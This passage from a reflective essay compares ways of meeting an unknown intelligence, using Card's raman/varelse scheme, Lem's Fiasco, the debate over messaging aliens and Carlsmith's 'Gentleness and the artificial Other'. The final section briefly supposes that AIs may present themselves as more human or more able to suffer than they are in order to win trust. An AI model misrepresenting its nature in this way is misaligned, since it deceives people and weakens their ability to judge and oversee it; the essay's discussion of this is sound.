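Finally, refusing a hostile mind's gifts scores zero only if the mind leaves alone the people who refuse. The settlers breathe air that the intelligence controls, so they can't completely avoid dealing with it.

### Strangers we can talk to

The table still requires probabilities for three kinds of motive, which the settlers can hardly estimate. In Orson Scott Card's novel *Speaker for the Dead* (1986), a philosopher sorts strangers by traits that are easier to observe. *What was the Philosophy from the Ender's Game series*, a discussion on a question-and-answer site, quotes the scheme in full. An *utlänning* is a human from another city or country of our world, and a *främling* is a human from another world. A *raman* belongs to another species, but we recognise it as human in the sense that matters. The last category, *varelse*, includes all the animals,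 because we cannot converse with them or guess why they act. Rowan (2011), in *Book Appreciation*, gives a koi carp as an example.

At the head of the opening chapter, which Macmillan has published online, the philosopher adds that the difference between raman and varelse lies "not in the creature judged, but in the creature judging". The Ender's Game Wiki describes two species that humans reclassify even though the species themselves have not changed. Humans regard the hive species that attacked Earth as varelse and almost exterminate it, then reclassify it as raman after a book presents its side. The pequeninos, small forest dwellers, are first classed as raman. Some humans start to call them varelse after the pequeninos kill two scientists, but then learn that the killings were meant as an honour. A pequenino killed in this way begins a new life as a tree, and the pequeninos did not know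 that humans do not.

A stranger who can talk with us may still be dangerous. The pequeninos spoke two human languages and were fond of the men they killed. Failure to communicate does not show hostility either. Simons, in *A Philosophy of First Contact*, cites the hive queen's later admission that her species attacked because it had not recognised humans as intelligent.

The settlers' intelligence would count as varelse, at least for now. The settlers can't negotiate with it, as the term implies, but the term would also cover the carp, the ocean on Solaris and an enemy that is keeping quiet. Silence may mean that a mind cannot talk, does not want to, or has not noticed anyone to talk to.

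Caution can also lead people to place a mind in this category. After destroying the hive species, Card's human government allows only minimal contact with the pequeninos and forbids its scientists to ask them direct questions. When the killings happen, the scientists are afraid to ask about the motive, which makes the pequeninos look more alien than they are. The settlers could make the same mistake if they never tried to signal the intelligence.

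### Contact sorted by its effects

Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, sort possible encounters by their effects on people. Beneficial encounters range from merely learning that aliens exist to getting their help with disease or poverty, and include a failed invasion that leaves behind useful technology. In neutral encounters, we never notice the aliens, or the trouble they cause roughly cancels the value of discovering them.

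Selfish aliens might deliberately harm us by eating or enslaving us. "Universalist" aliens, who value something such as life equally wherever it occurs, might destroy us because they could support more life with our resources, or because they saw our rapid growth as a threat to other civilisations. Aliens might also harm us unintentionally, through a disease, a runaway AI they had built, or the demoralising effect of meeting a far superior culture. Baum and colleagues assign no probabilities, and they warn that the large number of harmful scenarios does not make harm likely.

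The settlers' intelligence is hard to place in this scheme. Its effects so far are beneficial, but the scheme divides only harm into intended and unintended. If the clean air is only a by-product, it is an unintended benefit, and the scheme has no category for that. The settlers also can't use the scheme to work out which scenario they are in.

The paper by Baum and colleagues is useful as a list of things to prepare for. They advise people to start any conversation with aliens using simple mathematics and to avoid discussing human biology, since a hostile listener could use it to design a weapon. Quarantine makes sense whether visitors are kind or cruel, because both could carry diseases. The settlers should also measure the oxygen in their air regularly, whatever they believe about the intelligence. Baum and colleagues also point out that aliens may disagree among themselves, as people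 do. The settlers have assumed that one mind cleaned the air and is now purifying the river, but there may be several.

### Taking silence for hostility

In Lem's *Fiasco* (1986), ten people aboard the spaceship *Hermes* try to meet the inhabitants of the planet Quinta. Heller's *Fiasco by Stanisław Lem* (2022) traces how the attempt goes wrong. The captain, Steergard, agrees at the start that the ship will go home if the Quintans do not want contact. The Quintans jam their own radio channels and answer no signals. The crew find objects in space that look like military equipment. They don't know what the objects are for, but they theorize that the planet is at war with itself and never consider that the Quintans may simply want to be left alone.

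The crew send down an unmanned probe, and four missiles pursue it. The probe's computer blows up the probe to avoid capture, destroying the missiles too. The missiles may have been exploring, as the probe was, but the crew take them to be hostile. After another ambiguous incident, the crew destroy Quinta's moon to show their strength. The Quintans interfere, and large pieces of the moon fall on the planet. The crew blame the Quintans, and after losing an unmanned decoy ship, the crew shatter the ring of ice around Quinta. Steergard then threatens to destroy all life on the planet unless the Quintans communicate. The Quintans let one man, Mark Tempe, land. He becomes so absorbed in exploring that he forgets to send the agreed signal, and his own ship fires on the place where he is standing.

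The Quintans' silence, which started the conflict, was poor evidence of hostility. If a hostile species would stay silent 80% of the time and a private one 90% of the time, silence slightly favours privacy. Later evidence was worse because the crew had helped to create it. After the crew blew up the moon, even peaceful Quintans had good reason to disable the next ship that approached.

The crew could also have gone home, which would have wasted an expensive voyage but harmed nobody. Time's *Books* quotes one of them warning the captain that anything except retreat will end in a fiasco. *Fiasco* (2015), a chapter in a critical study of Lem, treats the Quintans as an allegorical reflection of ourselves, which recalls Snaut's remark about mirrors in *Solaris*.

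### Assuming goodwill

Other people are willing to take the opposite risk. In 1974 the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico sent a radio message towards a star cluster. The astronomer Martin Ryle, a Nobel laureate, responded by publicly proposing a ban on such messages. According to *Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI* (2017), people's views on sending messages generally reflect whether they already expected contact to do good or harm.

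*Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* (Haqq-Misra, 2018) gives the value of transmitting as *U* = *pM* − *C*, where *p* is the probability that aliens detect us, *M* is the expected value of their response, and *C* is the cost of transmitting. Nobody knows whether *M* is positive or negative, so Haqq-Misra describes three policies. "Precautionary malevolence" assumes that *M* is negative, so people should keep quiet. "Assumed benevolence" assumes that *M* is not negative, so people should transmit if the likely benefit justifies the cost. "Preliminary neutrality" sets *M* at zero and lets anyone willing to pay transmit until somebody discovers aliens. All transmission should then stop for a worldwide discussion.

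The third policy is less neutral than it sounds. *M* could be zero because aliens would do nothing, or because the chance of a cure for every disease exactly balanced the chance of extinction. Most people would want to treat these cases differently, since they could never recover from extinction.

Supporters of messaging argue that the danger already exists. Our radio broadcasts have been leaking into space for about a century, and *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space* (2012) reports the argument that sunlight reflected from the Earth would reveal life here anyway. The philosopher Susan Schneider replies, in Nautilus' *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien*, that our leaked signals are weak and soon blend into the galaxy's natural noise. If the supporters are right, a message adds little risk but perhaps also little benefit, because aliens who know about us and have not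 made contact may not be waiting for us to do so first. Douglas Vakoch, who heads an organisation that promotes messaging, thinks they might reply to a deliberate signal and argues, in a passage quoted in *Reworking the SETI Paradox* (2020), that sending one would test the idea.

*Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* adds that if every civilisation only listens, there is no point in listening. This is a good reason for somebody to transmit, but it doesn't show that newcomers with no defences should go first.

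Schneider's main worry is that even one hostile civilisation among millions could be catastrophic. A broadcast may reach no one, but it could also reach many civilisations, which makes it riskier than dealing with a single stranger. Suppose that one civilisation in a thousand is hostile and that a message reaches a thousand civilisations. The probability that at least one hostile civilisation receives it is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%, even though any given listener is almost certainly harmless.

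*Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate* (2011) calls for a moratorium on transmitting to aliens until there is an international consensus, because nobody can say the risk is zero. Requiring zero risk is too strict. It would also rule out listening, since a message from space could persuade people to build a dangerous device, as Baum and colleagues describe. A better argument for waiting is that people can send a message later but can't recall one they have sent. Waiting could mean missing advice from aliens on how to avoid some catastrophe, but a reply from fifty light years away would arrive a century after we transmitted, so transmitting is a poor way to get urgent help.

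Whether people assume the worst about aliens, as the crew of the *Hermes* did, or the best, as the keenest broadcasters do, the greatest danger is acting on that assumption in a way that nobody can undo. If the settlers avoid such acts, they can be wrong about the intelligence for a while and still correct their mistake.

### Gentleness without trust

Dealings can be limited without being cold. In "Gentleness and the artificial Other" (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for meeting unknown minds, including AIs, with curiosity and respect while remembering that they may be dangerous. He begins with the argument that advanced AIs would be frightening because they would be like a second intelligent species, more powerful than ours. He finds the comparison useful but far from conclusive, and regrets that it presents the AIs mainly as a threat.

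Carlsmith contrasts two documentaries. In *My Octopus Teacher*, the film-maker Craig Foster dives every day to visit a wild octopus. He moves his hand slightly towards her, and she reaches out and touches it. Carlsmith admires this gentleness but points out that Foster had little to fear. *Grizzly Man* is about Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among bears in Alaska and refused to put electric fences around his camp. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. One of the men who cleaned up the site said that Treadwell had behaved as if the bears were people in costumes.

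Carlsmith thinks Treadwell was right to see the bears as fellow creatures. But the bears did not have to see him that way. Respect for a creature depends on what it is and what it would be wrong to do to it, while trust is a prediction about what it will do. An electric fence would have protected Treadwell with almost no harm to the bears. Carlsmith calls combining respect with caution "the art of 'both'", and observes that people may defend themselves against enemy soldiers even though those soldiers also have fears and anxious mothers.

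Treadwell's mistake is easier to make with AIs because, as Carlsmith puts it, they will be the ones "wearing human costumes". Their developers train them to seem human, and they may have reasons to appear more human, or more capable of suffering, than they are.

Respect and trust may be hard to separate in practice. Treadwell once used a repellent spray on a bear, felt terrible grief at the pain he thought it had caused, and refused to use it again, so his sympathy weakened his defences. The settlers could reduce this risk by setting rules before they grow fond of the intelligence, though they could later vote to change them. For example, they could rule that nobody may close the waterworks without ten years of clean tests and a vote.

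Someone more trusting might object that the precautions are disrespectful. In Card's novel, a pequenino called Rooter complains that humans study his people but never let them past the fence to study humans. Rowan considers this kind of caution condescending and covertly colonial. The alternative in the novel is a treaty, although Rowan notes that the idea of a treaty may be foreign to the other side.

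Rooter's complaint is fair, because the humans take information and try to give none back. Even without a treaty, the settlers can do better by taking only the water they need, leaving the intelligence's works alone, and testing it openly. Limited trust isn't only for aliens. Carlsmith notes in *Being nicer than Clippy* that some of the thinking that leads people to distrust AIs with enormous power also leads them to distrust other humans with it. The intelligence may still dislike the tests, but if it cares about the settlers and understands their position, it will know that they cannot yet tell whether it is an enemy.
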